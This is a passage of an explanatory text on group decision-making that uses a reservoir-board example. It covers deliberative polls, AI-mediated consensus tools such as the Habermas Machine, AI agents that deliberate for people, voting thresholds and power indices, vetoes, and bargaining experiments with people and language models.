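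A group can have a purpose of its own in the limited sense that its positions come from its procedure and past commitments as well as its members' current opinions. This doesn't make the purpose good or settle which procedure the group should have used.

List told Franklin and Rachman (2026), in a *Q&A* about AI swarms (large groups of AI agents working together), that agency has three conditions. A system must represent its environment, have goals and be able to act on its environment to pursue them. A crowd moving through a public space doesn't qualify, even if it forms patterns that nobody planned, but a suitably organized company can. The reservoir board would also need a coherent view of its dam, but majority votes on each question may not produce one.

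A collection of AI agents can likewise produce a joint result without meeting List's conditions. NERDS (2026), a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, describes an experiment in which language models were paired at random and rewarded for choosing the same word. Each agent had access only to its own recent encounters and had no information that it belonged to a group. Some populations settled on the word their members were individually less likely to choose. Larger populations were more predictable, but the size at which the outcome became nearly certain ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Since the agents had no view of the whole group and no goal for it, they resemble List's crowd more than his company.

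Pooling judgments can also make a group wiser, as in Condorcet's jury theorem. List described a study of multiple-choice exams by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, in which a hypothetical student who always gave the class's most common answer did much better on average than the real students. The answers to exam questions usually don't depend on each other, so the discursive dilemma doesn't arise. But a swarm deciding whether a dam leaks, whether a repair is affordable and what to do next could contradict itself as the board did.

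List thinks the law on corporations offers at least a template for dealing with AI agents, because corporations are artificial agents too. Both can create what he calls responsibility gaps, in which nobody can trace a harm to particular people. If the board votes against the repair and the dam bursts, one member can say he thought the repair was unaffordable, and another can say she saw no leak. Corporate liability fills this gap by making the organization itself pay. A court can take a company's assets, but List considers how to sanction an AI system an open question.

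## Deliberation and the drafting of common texts

When the three members at the dam disagreed, every procedure for combining their answers took those answers as fixed, but discussion can change them. If the town's member had shown the trust's member a wet patch below the wall, he might have accepted that the dam leaks. The trust's member already thought a repair was affordable, so he would then have voted for it, and the majority views would no longer have contradicted each other.

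Discussion can also bring up options and objections that nobody put on the ballot. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States changed its rules for allocating donated kidneys. The old system counted how long patients had waited and how many years of life a transplant would probably add. Critics asked whether this was unfair to the elderly and ignored how urgently some patients needed a kidney. After a 20-year process that included several rounds of public consultation, a new formula weighed ten variables, and doctors and patient groups both praised it.

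A group can also write a text that its members accept for different reasons. The activists and fundamentalists behind the Colorado agreement on HIV never settled on a shared purpose for the policy. A vote between "public health" and "morality" would have selected one purpose, but it would not have produced the document that both sides accepted.

### A deliberative poll

The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll to find out what ordinary people would think about an issue if they had the time and information to consider it. It works as follows:

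1. The organizers draw a random sample of the population and survey its opinions.
2. They give everyone briefing materials that set out the arguments on each side.
3. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, each with a moderator.
4. They put their questions to experts who hold different views.
5. They answer the original survey again.
6. The organizers compare any changes with those in a control group that did not attend.

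An observer of one of these events explained in Democracy Journal that participants don't vote at the end because no political authority is waiting for their judgment. The event can therefore succeed without anyone having to concede.

Deliberation may also make majority cycles less likely by bringing preferences closer to single-peaked. One measure of this closeness is the largest share of people whose rankings all fit the same line. In the board's second year, seven of the nine members fit a line with plan B in the middle, and the river trust's two do not. If discussion calmed the trust's fears about the pumping station and its two members went back to ranking the plans C, B, A, all nine would fit, and B would beat both other plans.

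In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) compared participants' rankings before and after deliberative polls and found that the rankings moved closer to single-peaked. The effect was stronger on less prominent issues, where people presumably had fewer settled opinions. Participants had to see the dispute in similar terms, but they did not have to agree on a policy. A shared view of the dispute can leave out some members' concerns. If the board comes to see its choice as farms against town, a member who mainly worries about water bills may find no place for her concern in the discussion.

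### America in One Room

In 2019, 523 registered voters met in Dallas for a four-day deliberative poll called America in One Room. According to Ms. Magazine, they discussed immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy with help from moderators and policy experts. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues analysed the results in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021).

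The survey covered 49 proposals, and Democrats and Republicans began far apart on 26 of them. Stanford News (2021) reports that the parties moved closer on 22 of those 26, and that 19 of the changes were statistically significant. A control group of 844 voters who stayed at home changed little, so the news that week can't explain the result. But the participants also had briefing materials, access to experts and several days together, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these from the effect of discussion.

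According to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), participants eventually went back to their old views, although they remained more likely to be active in civic life. This reversal matters less to a group that decides at the end of the weekend, but if the reservoir board needs the farmers to put up with a plan for several summers, it can't rely on how they felt when the meeting closed.

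Preparation can improve the discussion itself. Revel (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, ran an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 small groups. Before the discussion, some participants talked to a chatbot that helped them examine their views without steering them. Their groups scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on an index of discussion quality than groups whose members had reflected alone or not at all. The benefit was greatest where members disagreed.

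Adding an AI facilitator may have less effect. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three divided money between charities. Participants were equally satisfied with and without a facilitator, and felt about equally heard.

### The Habermas Machine

A deliberative poll measures opinions without producing a common text. A human mediator usually drafts that text, but can take in only a limited number of opinions. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tried giving this job to language models. They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in Britain.

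Groups of about five people considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person wrote a short opinion in private. One model then drafted many possible group statements, and a second model, trained on earlier participants' rankings, predicted how each member would rank them. The machine used these predictions to run a simulated election. Its voting rule ignored near-copies, so drafting many similar statements could not change the result, whereas the town's extra versions of plan B did change it under the Borda count. The members then ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The machine revised the statement, and the members ranked the new versions.

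In 75 of the groups, one person acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for statements the others preferred. Members chose the machine's statement over the mediator's 56 per cent of the time, a modest advantage over people who were not professional mediators. After the round of criticism, members preferred the revised statement to the first one about two times in three.

The process left groups less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the share of members on the larger side minus the share on the smaller, so a three-to-two split scored 20 points and a four-to-one split scored 60. Average agreement rose by about eight points. In one set, the share of groups that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Agreement didn't change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, but it did rise in the rounds that a human mediator won, so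 the gain may come more from private mediation than from the machine.

Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average and had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. Opinions still moved towards the majority more often than away from it.

The researchers also held a virtual assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. On five of nine issues, they found some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. The share who wanted fewer people in prison, for example, rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit did not move. The assembly had no expert testimony and the machine did not check facts, so the procedure could not correct a mistake that everyone shared.

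Later tests have given less support to parts of the method. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reran the procedure with a small open model and between 1 and 50 candidate statements. More candidates brought no clear improvement, and simply keeping the best-scoring draft worked better. However, language models calculated these scores, whereas the original machine used a predictor trained on real people's rankings. Simulating an election probably helps little unless the votes are predicted well.

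Summaries written without a round of criticism can also neglect minorities. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 opinions on ten questions and had 18 models summarize them. The summaries consistently under-represented minority views.

Tessler and colleagues had tested only small groups, and in their 2026 paper they warn that a machine writing for the approval of thousands of people might produce short, bland statements. They suggest dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding a common statement for each table, and then combining the statements ten at a time. Residents could check the text at every level. But if a minority had one member at each table, its point might be left out in the first round.

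### Several statements instead of one

*Generative Social Choice* (2023) instead proposed a short list of statements that represents a group's opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. A language model predicts how much each person would agree with any statement and writes new statements to suit a chosen set of people.

Suppose the nine board members want three statements, each representing three members. The process looks for the statement and group of three that make the group's least satisfied member as satisfied as possible. It then sets those three members aside and repeats the search with the rest. The town's three members might get one statement, three of the farmers another, and the last farmer and the trust's two members the third. With the first year's rankings, the third statement might support plan C, which was then the trust's first choice and the farmers' second.

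The method guarantees a form of justified representation. If three members are unhappy with their assigned statements and propose another, at least one of them will rate it no higher than the happiest of the three rates her current statement. The guarantee covers any statement that someone could write, not only those on a list, but it depends on the model predicting people's ratings correctly. A follow-up by Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) extended the guarantees to models that make small errors and to lists with a limit on total length.

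A list like this shows the board where its members stand without pretending that they agree. It doesn't tell them which plan to adopt.

### Agents that deliberate for people

The Habermas Machine still required people to write, rank and criticize. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with AI agents that take part on a person's behalf.

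A language model wrote life stories for simulated people. An agent interviewed each person and then joined a discussion with other agents, while a separate AI drafted and revised the policy. In 1,000 of these deliberations, the agents wrote rules in prose for governing swarms of AI agents. Every deliberation ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed, and the simulated people were readily satisfied with the results.

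The researchers then asked the agents to agree on something harder: how to divide a fixed budget among four priorities, where more money for one meant less for the others. On privacy, for instance, the priorities were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, less data collection, and personal ownership of data. The outcomes now varied, and some people could end up worse off.

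This second experiment comprised 5,947 deliberations. The researchers measured an agent's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one its person wanted. For example, if someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group chose 25 per cent for each, the match was 80 out of 100, because a fifth of the money was allocated differently.

Agents had more influence if their instructions told them to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. Speaking later and asking for specific percentages also helped. Honest figures helped more than exaggerated ones, whereas exaggeration is effective when a board simply averages its members' requests. Instructions to argue more analytically made no significant difference, but the underlying model did. Agents built on Claude-Opus-5 had the most influence, and those built on Mistral-Large had the least. With almost 6,000 deliberations,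 even small effects can be statistically significant, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of these effects than of their practical importance.

The third experiment involved 746 real people from the United States. Each of them tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics:

| Process | What the participant did | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
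| Direct discussion | Debated with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Agent representation | Gave an interview to an agent, which then debated for them | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Gave an interview to one AI, which wrote the policy alone | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure is consistent with the results of the questionnaire people answered after each process. On the ten-point ratings in the table, agents closed only a little over half of the gap. They did better on fairness, and people rated them about as highly as direct discussion.

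Even in the direct discussion, the participant was the only human. The study therefore shows that people would rather argue with machines directly than have a machine argue for them, but it doesn't show how either compares with a meeting of real people. Asked to imagine that comparison, participants split evenly between agents and a discussion with other humans.

### Unequal speaking power

In ordinary meetings, people of higher status tend to speak more, and men often speak more than women. The agents each sent one message per round under an alias, which removed these advantages, but the experiment revealed new ones. A farmer who tells his agent to be long-winded and stubborn may get more water than a neighbour who tells hers to be brief and polite. If everyone learns to do this, the advantage disappears but the discussion gets worse. In the survey, 80 per cent of participants were at least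 moderately worried about such manipulation.

Some of this is easier to correct among agents than among people. The organizers can limit the length of messages, vary the speaking order and give everyone the same model. They can also rerun a discussion with different settings to see whether the result changes, which is impossible with a human meeting. Anthis and colleagues suggest giving each agent a fixed number of turns, though nobody has tested how this would affect the results. None of these measures would help a person whose agent misrepresents their views. Tessler and colleagues point out that models may be worse at predicting the preferences of people who don't write in standard English.

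### Vague agreement

People can agree quickly on a text that leaves their dispute unresolved, so the number who accept it is a poor measure of its quality. All nine board members would probably sign a statement that the reservoir must serve every user fairly, with due regard for the river. But the statement rules out none of the three plans, so in the first dry summer each group could quote it in support of its own plan.

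Language models can make this problem worse if their designers reward them only for approval. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) studies a public platform where people's agents write and rank statements for them. It compares ten ways of producing a statement from the same opinions. The platform's own method was the most representative, but two AI judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for how easily a policymaker could act on them. A single model told to be specific scored 3.9 and 2.9.

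The judges disagreed about how much support the statements lost by being specific. Both compared the specific statements with ordinary summaries from the same model. Among the agents for whom a judge reached a clear verdict, one judge found the specific statement more representative for 26 per cent, and the other for 87 per cent. The trade-off between specificity and support may therefore be milder than the first judge's scores suggest. The Colorado agreement also shows that people can accept a specific text, even one that names measures each side dislikes.

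Some critics object to making agreement the goal. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the Habermas Machine overemphasizes it. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, questions what kind of agreement an automatic consensus generator can produce. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes Volpe as arguing that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025) reports that Habermas publicly dissociated himself from the project in April 2025 and said that its researchers had misunderstood his theory.

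Tessler and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a group statement can describe a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. This is a good defence of a statement that sets out the disagreement, but not of one that hides it. The board could check whether its members agree on more than the wording by asking each of them separately how much water every group would get under the text in a dry August, then comparing the answers.

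A system can also report disagreement as a result. *KITA AI* (Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for policymakers. It creates AI personas for the people a policy would affect, including the main opponents, and has them debate proposals under formal rules. A persona must quote any argument it attacks, and it concedes the point if it leaves an objection unanswered. If no proposal survives the debate with everyone's support, the system reports that the personas did not converge. It also sets out the reasons for each position and assesses the proposals by several standards, such as the United Nations' development goals.

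For the reservoir, such a report might show that the farmers and the town agree about fixing the leaks but not about who should get less water in August. The board could then approve the repairs quickly and spend its time on how to share the water in August.

The personas are not real stakeholders, and Mayoral-Macau and colleagues warn against treating their debates as public consultation. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) supports the warning with experiments on agents built from the survey records of a real panel that had considered whether to resume a construction project. Before deliberating, between 29 and 89 per cent of the agents favoured resuming it, depending on the model. Afterwards, with all six models, a majority favoured halting it, and the agents did not reproduce the real panel's changes of opinion. Agents that never heard from the others ended up with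 similar views, so the discussion had little effect.

Groups of language models also tend to agree too much. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) compared them with the human groups whose discussions they replayed. If KITA AI has the same tendency, its reports of disagreement among personas deserve more attention than its reports of agreement.

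### Loss of agency

Palomo Hernández also objects that the Habermas Machine keeps participants apart and lets them only write and rate opinions. A language model even wrote the questions, using a few examples from the researchers, who then vetted its output. A board that used the machine could at least write its own questions. A farmer may admit to the machine in private what he would not say in front of his neighbours, but he gets no chance to build trust with the townspeople, which he may need when the plan comes into force.

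Agents take the person out of the discussion altogether. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, one participant wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and another felt a lack of agency despite the interview. More accurate agents might not solve this, because participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their views on accuracy explained almost none of their preference for direct discussion. They seem to have valued taking part for its own sake.

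They also changed their minds slightly less when an agent spoke for them. Their preferred budgets shifted by 13.9 percentage points on average, compared with 15.4 in direct discussion. The difference is small, perhaps because people could still learn from the interview and from watching the debate. On a platform like Habermolt, where agents join discussions while their users are away, people may learn much less.

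The best argument for using agents is that most people can't attend most of the discussions that affect them. A farmer at harvest time may have to choose between sending an agent and having no say. Agents could also discuss confidential information that a company or government would not show to the public. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation rather than to replace it.

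That requires people to check what their agents say, and so far few do. Of 91 people whose Habermolt agents had submitted opinions for them, only 8 had ever revised one. Opinions that agents wrote on their own were also more alike than those based on an interview about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues found that correcting an agent changes only its future contributions, so the user has to find and change earlier ones one at a time. People use agents to save time, but this work grows as an agent joins more discussions.

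## Proposal rights, approval thresholds and vetoes

A discussion may leave the board with a text that most members like, but they still need a rule for deciding whether they have adopted it. Groups that decide things regularly usually settle this in advance with a governance protocol, the standing rules on who may propose, who may vote, how many must agree, who can block and how the rules change. The reservoir board's protocol might look like this:

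| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Membership | Four seats for the farmers, three for the town, two for the river trust |
| Right to propose | Any two members can put a plan to a vote |
| Threshold (the share of votes a proposal needs) | More than half of the votes cast |
| Quorum (the minimum participation) | Six members present |
| Veto | The trust can block any plan that takes the river below a minimum flow |
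| Delay before execution | A plan takes effect 14 days after the vote |
| Amendment | Seven votes to change any of these rules |

The quorum and the approval threshold affect each other. Suppose five members support a plan and the four farmers oppose it. If the farmers attend, they lose by five to four. If they stay at home, only five members are present, so the vote is invalid and the plan fails. The quorum therefore lets the farmers veto a plan that they don't have enough votes to defeat. The board could remove the reason to stay away by dropping the quorum and requiring five votes in favour, because an absence would then have the same effect as a vote against.

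The delay gives the losers time to find a mistake, appeal to a court or sell up before the plan binds them. But waiting through a dry June may kill an orchard, so the board might let eight members waive the delay.

The rule for amending the protocol limits what its other rules can achieve. If five votes could change the protocol, a seven-vote threshold for new plans would protect nobody, because the same five members could lower the threshold and then pass the plan. But if changes needed all nine votes, any member who benefited from a bad rule could keep it forever.

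### The price of a higher threshold

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the standard account of how to choose a threshold in 1962. Their chapter, Econlib's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, imagines someone choosing a rule before she knows which issues will come up or which side she will be on. She expects two kinds of cost:

- External costs are the harm she suffers from decisions that others make against her wishes. They fall as the threshold rises, and reach zero at unanimity because she can then refuse anything that would hurt her.
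- Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, together with the value of the deals that the group never manages to make. They rise with the threshold, and very steeply near unanimity.

The best threshold has the lowest total cost. Decision costs climb steeply near unanimity because members become impossible to replace. If a plan needs five of nine votes and one supporter demands far too much in return for his, the others can look for someone else, but they can't do that if the plan needs all nine.

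The canal in the pivotal mechanism example is worth $50,000 to the farmers and costs the town $30,000 and the trust $10,000. The farmers could pay the town $33,000 and the trust $13,000, and all three groups would gain. But if all three must consent, each knows that the others will lose the whole $10,000 surplus if it refuses, so each can hold out for nearly all of it. Buchanan and Tullock expected the rewards to go to the most stubborn bargainer.

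The possibility of such payments also answers the common objection that unanimity blocks projects that help most people a lot and hurt a few slightly. Miller and Vanberg point out in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining* that the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, so some version of the project could in principle win everyone's consent. The problem is the time and effort it takes to find and agree on that version.

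Buchanan and Tullock concluded that a group should use different thresholds for different decisions. When a decision could take away their property, people will accept slow decisions in return for protection. They give the example of changing the permitted use of land, which can require near-consensus among the neighbours. The board might require seven votes to cut a farm's legal water right and five to repair a pump.

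They saw nothing special about a simple majority, and thought that 51 per cent of voters was not much better than 49. But a simple majority is the lowest threshold at which two opposing camps can't both win. If four of the nine votes were enough, the farmers could adopt plan A in the morning and the other five members could replace it with plan B in the afternoon.

More seriously, real members know which group they belong to. The farmers can predict that most disputes will set them against the town, so they will judge every threshold by how it treats farmers. Econlib's chapter concedes that the theory has little relevance to a society with predictable, lasting coalitions, one of which has a clear advantage when the rules are written. It also assumes that people choose the rules themselves unanimously. This assumption sets aside a regress like the one over membership, because any other way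 of choosing the rules would itself need a rule.

### The case for a simple majority

A different calculation does favour a simple majority. Suppose each of the nine members is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal, whatever the others think. One member can then work out how often she will fail to get her way:

| Votes needed | A plan passes against her vote | A plan fails despite her vote | Total |
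|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 7% | 39% |
| 5 | 18% | 18% | 36% |
| 6 | 7% | 32% | 39% |
| 7 | 2% | 43% | 45% |
| 9 | 0% | 50% | 50% |

Majority rule is the best approval threshold for members who are equally likely to be on either side of a vote. The political scientist Douglas Rae found this result, and *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor, 1969) proved it. However the members split, majority rule sides with the larger camp, so it disappoints as few of them as possible and gives each the best chance of winning.

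In the Rae-Taylor argument, a plan that passes against a member's vote is no worse for her than a plan that fails despite her support. If the first is three times as bad for her, the total loss is lowest when approval requires seven votes instead of five. The argument is therefore compatible with Buchanan and Tullock's, and the board can choose between five and seven by judging how much worse it is to suffer a harmful plan than to miss a useful one.

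The theorem also assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey generalized it to unequal stakes, where total utility is highest when each person gets votes in proportion to their stake. Under that rule, the town's treatment plant would pass, as it does under quadratic voting, but someone would first have to measure the stakes.

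Finally, members' opinions may not be independent. *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* (Schmitz and Tröger, 2010) shows that majority rule is often the best strategyproof rule that treats voters alike, but that other rules can be better for everyone when preferences are correlated. Another rule might therefore be better for a board where four farmers usually vote together.

### The liberum veto

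The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth came close to requiring unanimity in its parliament, the Sejm. From the middle of the seventeenth century, the liberum veto, or free veto, allowed any deputy to end a session by calling out an objection, which also cancelled everything the session had already passed. The veto was justified on the grounds that all nobles were equal, so a majority had no right to overrule even one.

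At first, deputies objected to single laws, and colleagues often persuaded or frightened them into giving way. In 1669 a deputy broke up a whole session before it had finished its work, and in 1688 a session collapsed before electing its presiding officer. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed no laws, 32 of them because of the veto. Russia and Prussia bribed deputies to block reforms that would have strengthened the country. Reformers avoided the veto by holding sessions under special rules that suspended it, and one such session abolished it in 1791. Two years later, Russia and Prussia forced another such session to approve the second partition of the country.

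Giving every member a veto makes obstruction easy. An outsider who wants to block a popular plan on the nine-member board has to bribe five members if approval requires five votes, three if it requires seven, and only one if it requires nine.

The Polish rule was also harsher than ordinary unanimity, because a deputy who disliked one tax could void every other law of the session. By contrast, the trust's veto in the board's protocol covers only the river's minimum flow, so it can't be used to hold up a pump repair. The liberum veto did restrain kings when much of Europe was moving towards absolute monarchy. Its history is strong evidence against an unlimited veto in a large assembly, but weaker evidence against requiring three neighbours to agree on how to share a river.

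### Weight is not power

Raising the threshold doesn't protect every minority, and it can leave one with no influence at all. Suppose each of the board's groups votes as a bloc, with 4, 3 and 2 votes. Lionel Penrose in 1946, and later John Banzhaf, proposed measuring a voter's power by how often its votes are decisive. To calculate the Banzhaf index:

1. List every combination of groups with enough votes to pass a proposal.
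2. In each combination, mark every group whose departure would make the proposal fail. These groups are critical.
3. Divide the number of times each group is critical by the total for all groups.

The farmers and the town together have 7 votes, the farmers and the trust have 6, the town and the trust have 5, and all three have 9. No group has 5 votes on its own.

If the threshold is 5, any two groups can pass a proposal, and both are critical because neither could pass it alone. When all three agree, none is critical, since any two would be enough. Each group is therefore critical in two coalitions, so all three have equal power, although the farmers have twice as many votes as the trust.

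If the threshold is 6, the town and the trust can no longer win together, because they have only 5 votes between them. The farmers are therefore critical in every winning coalition, whether they join with the town, the trust or both. The town and the trust are each critical only when they join the farmers without the other. This gives the farmers three of the five critical positions.

| Threshold | Winning combinations | Times critical (farmers, town, trust) | Share of power |
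|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Any two groups, or all three | 2, 2, 2 | Equal |
| 6 | Farmers and town, farmers and trust, or all three | 3, 1, 1 | 60%, 20%, 20% |
| 7 | Farmers and town, or all three | 2, 2, 0 | 50%, 50%, 0% |
| 8 or 9 | All three | 1, 1, 1 | Equal |

At a threshold of 7, the trust has two seats but no power. If the farmers and the town agree, they don't need its votes, and if they disagree, its votes can't bring either of them to 7. Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 to protect minorities would therefore shut out the smallest one. At 8, the trust can veto any proposal.

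The index counts every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic if, for example, the town and the trust nearly always side together against the farmers. Other measures give somewhat different numbers. The Shapley-Shubik index is calculated by adding the groups to a proposal one at a time, in every possible order, and counting how often each group brings the total up to the threshold. At a threshold of 6, the farmers do so in four of the six orders, which gives them 67 per cent. Both indices also depend on each group voting as a bloc. If all nine members voted independently, every seat would have the same power at every threshold.

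### A sole proposer and a bad fallback

Vetoes and thresholds determine which proposals fail, but someone must first make them. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, studied an agency with the sole right to propose a budget to voters. The voters can accept the proposal or reject it and get a fallback set in advance by law.

When the board chose how much water the farms should get, the farmers wanted 10 units, the trust 6 (the median) and the town 3. If the farmers alone can propose an amount and there is a single vote, they need the trust's support. The trust will accept any amount at least as close to 6 as the fallback is.

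| Farms' water under the fallback | The most the farmers can get |
|---|---|
| 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 0 | 10 |

The farmers do best when rejection would leave their farms with almost nothing. In Nash's bargaining theory, a worse fallback weakens the side that has it. Here a worse fallback helps the farmers because the trust also dislikes it and can't make a counter-offer.

Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more money voters will approve for a new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a bridge so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. The best size of bridge under a cost-benefit analysis would usually be the same whatever the state of the old one.

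They also proposed a test using school boards in Oregon, which could spend up to a limit without asking the voters. The limit was based on a figure from 1916 that grew by 6 per cent a year. In districts with a low limit, rejecting the budget could leave the schools with nothing. The model predicts that these districts will spend more than similar districts with a high limit, whereas a simple median-voter theory predicts no difference.

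The same reasoning led them to warn against "zero-base" budgeting, a reform under which a programme's budget would fall to zero unless Congress renewed it. The reform was meant to cut spending, but when legislators were unwilling to close a programme, the agency could use the threat of closure to get a larger budget. A safer fallback, such as last year's budget, would weaken that threat.

The model assumes that the proposer knows everyone's preferences, that everyone votes and that there is no second chance. The theorem by Ali and colleagues on repeated proposals shows that a second chance doesn't necessarily help the voters if the same person makes every proposal. The board would do better to let other members propose. If the trust could propose 6 units, a majority would prefer that to any other amount.

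### Majority and unanimity in the laboratory

Experiments have tested whether requiring unanimity makes people bargain harder. Miller and Vanberg had 48 people at Oxford divide £20 in groups of three. A randomly chosen proposal went to a vote, and if it failed, the sum shrank by 10 per cent and the group tried again. In theory, the first proposal should always pass. After a rejection, each player can expect a third of what is left, which is 30 per cent of the current sum. A proposer should therefore offer 30 per cent to each person whose vote they need, keeping 70 per cent under majority rule and 40 per cent under unanimity.

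In the experiment, 87 per cent of first proposals passed under majority rule and 70 per cent under unanimity. Some of this gap would exist even if people voted the same way under both rules, since three people agree less often than two. But individuals were also tougher under unanimity, where 64 per cent refused a share of about 30 per cent, compared with 48 per cent under majority rule. Refusing is less risky under unanimity because the next deal can't leave anyone out.

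In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) removed most of the procedure. Their 105 participants also bargained in groups of three, but anyone could make or accept a proposal at any time by clicking on a diagram of possible divisions. The sum they were dividing shrank by 10 per cent every ten seconds.

| | Majority | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|
| Games with costly delay | 25% | 46% |
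| Share of the money lost | 4% | 15% |
| Deals that gave one player nothing | 72% | Under 1% |

These results quantify Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off. A player's average share was 32 per cent of the original sum under majority rule and 28 per cent under unanimity, but majority rule left a player with nothing about one time in four. Someone who needed to receive at least something might reasonably choose unanimity, even though it is slower.

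Under majority rule, players learned to leave someone out, and the share of deals that did so rose from 37 per cent in the first game to 84 per cent in the last. However, the advantage of proposing largely disappeared. Most unequal deals under majority rule favoured another player over the proposer, probably because the excluded player could always try to break up a pair by offering one of them more. This fits Romer and Rosenthal's model, in which the proposer has power because no one else can make a competing proposal.

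Later experiments qualify these findings. Buchanan and Tullock expected unanimity to become especially slow and difficult in large groups. Miller and Vanberg's *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* (2014) found that larger groups took longer under both majority and unanimity rule, but that unanimity did not add more delay in large groups than in small ones. In Merkel and Vanberg's *Multilateral bargaining with subjective claims under majority vs. unanimity rule*, players earned the money in a quiz before dividing it, and majority rule mostly produced the same inclusive divisions as unanimity. People seem less willing to exclude someone who helped create what they are sharing. The board's three groups would have been in that position if they had all paid for the dam.

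Delay can also be useful. In *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2022) let the sum change unpredictably, so it was sometimes worth waiting for a larger one. In theory, groups that decide by majority may then settle too early, while groups that need unanimity never do, and the experiment supported this. A member of today's majority may not belong to tomorrow's, so she has a reason to take the deal on offer. If the board expects a much better rainfall forecast next week, a majority afraid of breaking up may still vote today.

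### Language models with a veto

Stakeholders can use a veto to prevent a harmful decision, but not to produce a good one. Fuad Ali studied this in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), using language models to represent three groups. Each model had instructions to get the most points for its own group. One model made the only final offer, and then all three voted on it. If the offer failed, each group got its fallback.

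OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played 12 games in which the groups' interests conflicted. Each game had eight plans, exactly one of which was a compromise that would benefit all three groups. Ali ran two versions of each game under each voting rule:

- Under majority rule, 15 of 24 offers passed, all of them at one group's expense.
- Under unanimity, two of 24 passed, both of which benefited everyone.

Unanimity prevented the harm but usually left the groups with the fallback. Voters rarely had the chance to approve the compromise, since the proposer put it to a final vote in only two of the 24 unanimity games. The other two representatives never suggested it in their counter-offers.

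A separate study used Qwen3-Next-80B, a model from Alibaba, and simpler games with four plans. The representative whose group stood to lose from the proposer's favourite plan could first ask for a different one. The points in one game were:

| Plan | Proposer's group | Requesting group | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | 51 | 58 | 60 |
| Offered | 77 | 33 | 71 |
| Another compromise | 57 | 47 | 50 |
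| Fallback | 41 | 42 | 42 |

The proposer offered the plan that would give its own group 77 points, although the requesting group would lose 9 points and had a veto. The offer failed, and the proposer's group got 41 points when it could have had 57. The requesting group's representative had asked for a plan that was better for everyone, but anyone who saw only the votes would conclude that the group had blocked a deal.

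That representative asked for such a plan in all 60 games. When reminded that the offer needed three votes, the proposer got a mutually beneficial plan passed in only 6 of them. Ali then gave another copy of the proposer the same information plus the number of groups that would gain from each plan. Mutually beneficial agreements rose to 31 of 60, an increase of about 42 percentage points (95 per cent interval 19 to 59). Across both conditions, all 37 offers that helped everyone passed, and the group that would have lost vetoed each of the other 83.

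The improvement is large but starts from a very low level. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so a proposer choosing at random would have offered one of them about half the time, roughly as often as the proposer with the numbers did. That proposer may only have learned to pick a plan marked "3". Automatically putting the requested plan to the vote would have offered everyone a gain in all 60 games, though Ali didn't test this.

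The games were also much simpler than most real negotiations, with short menus, known payoffs and a single final offer. Within each study, one model played all three roles. Ali used only one model, and only the unanimity rule, to test how the numbers affected agreements. Stronger models might find the compromise without help. Even so, the results suggest that a board with a veto should let members other than the chair put plans on the ballot.

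### Rough consensus

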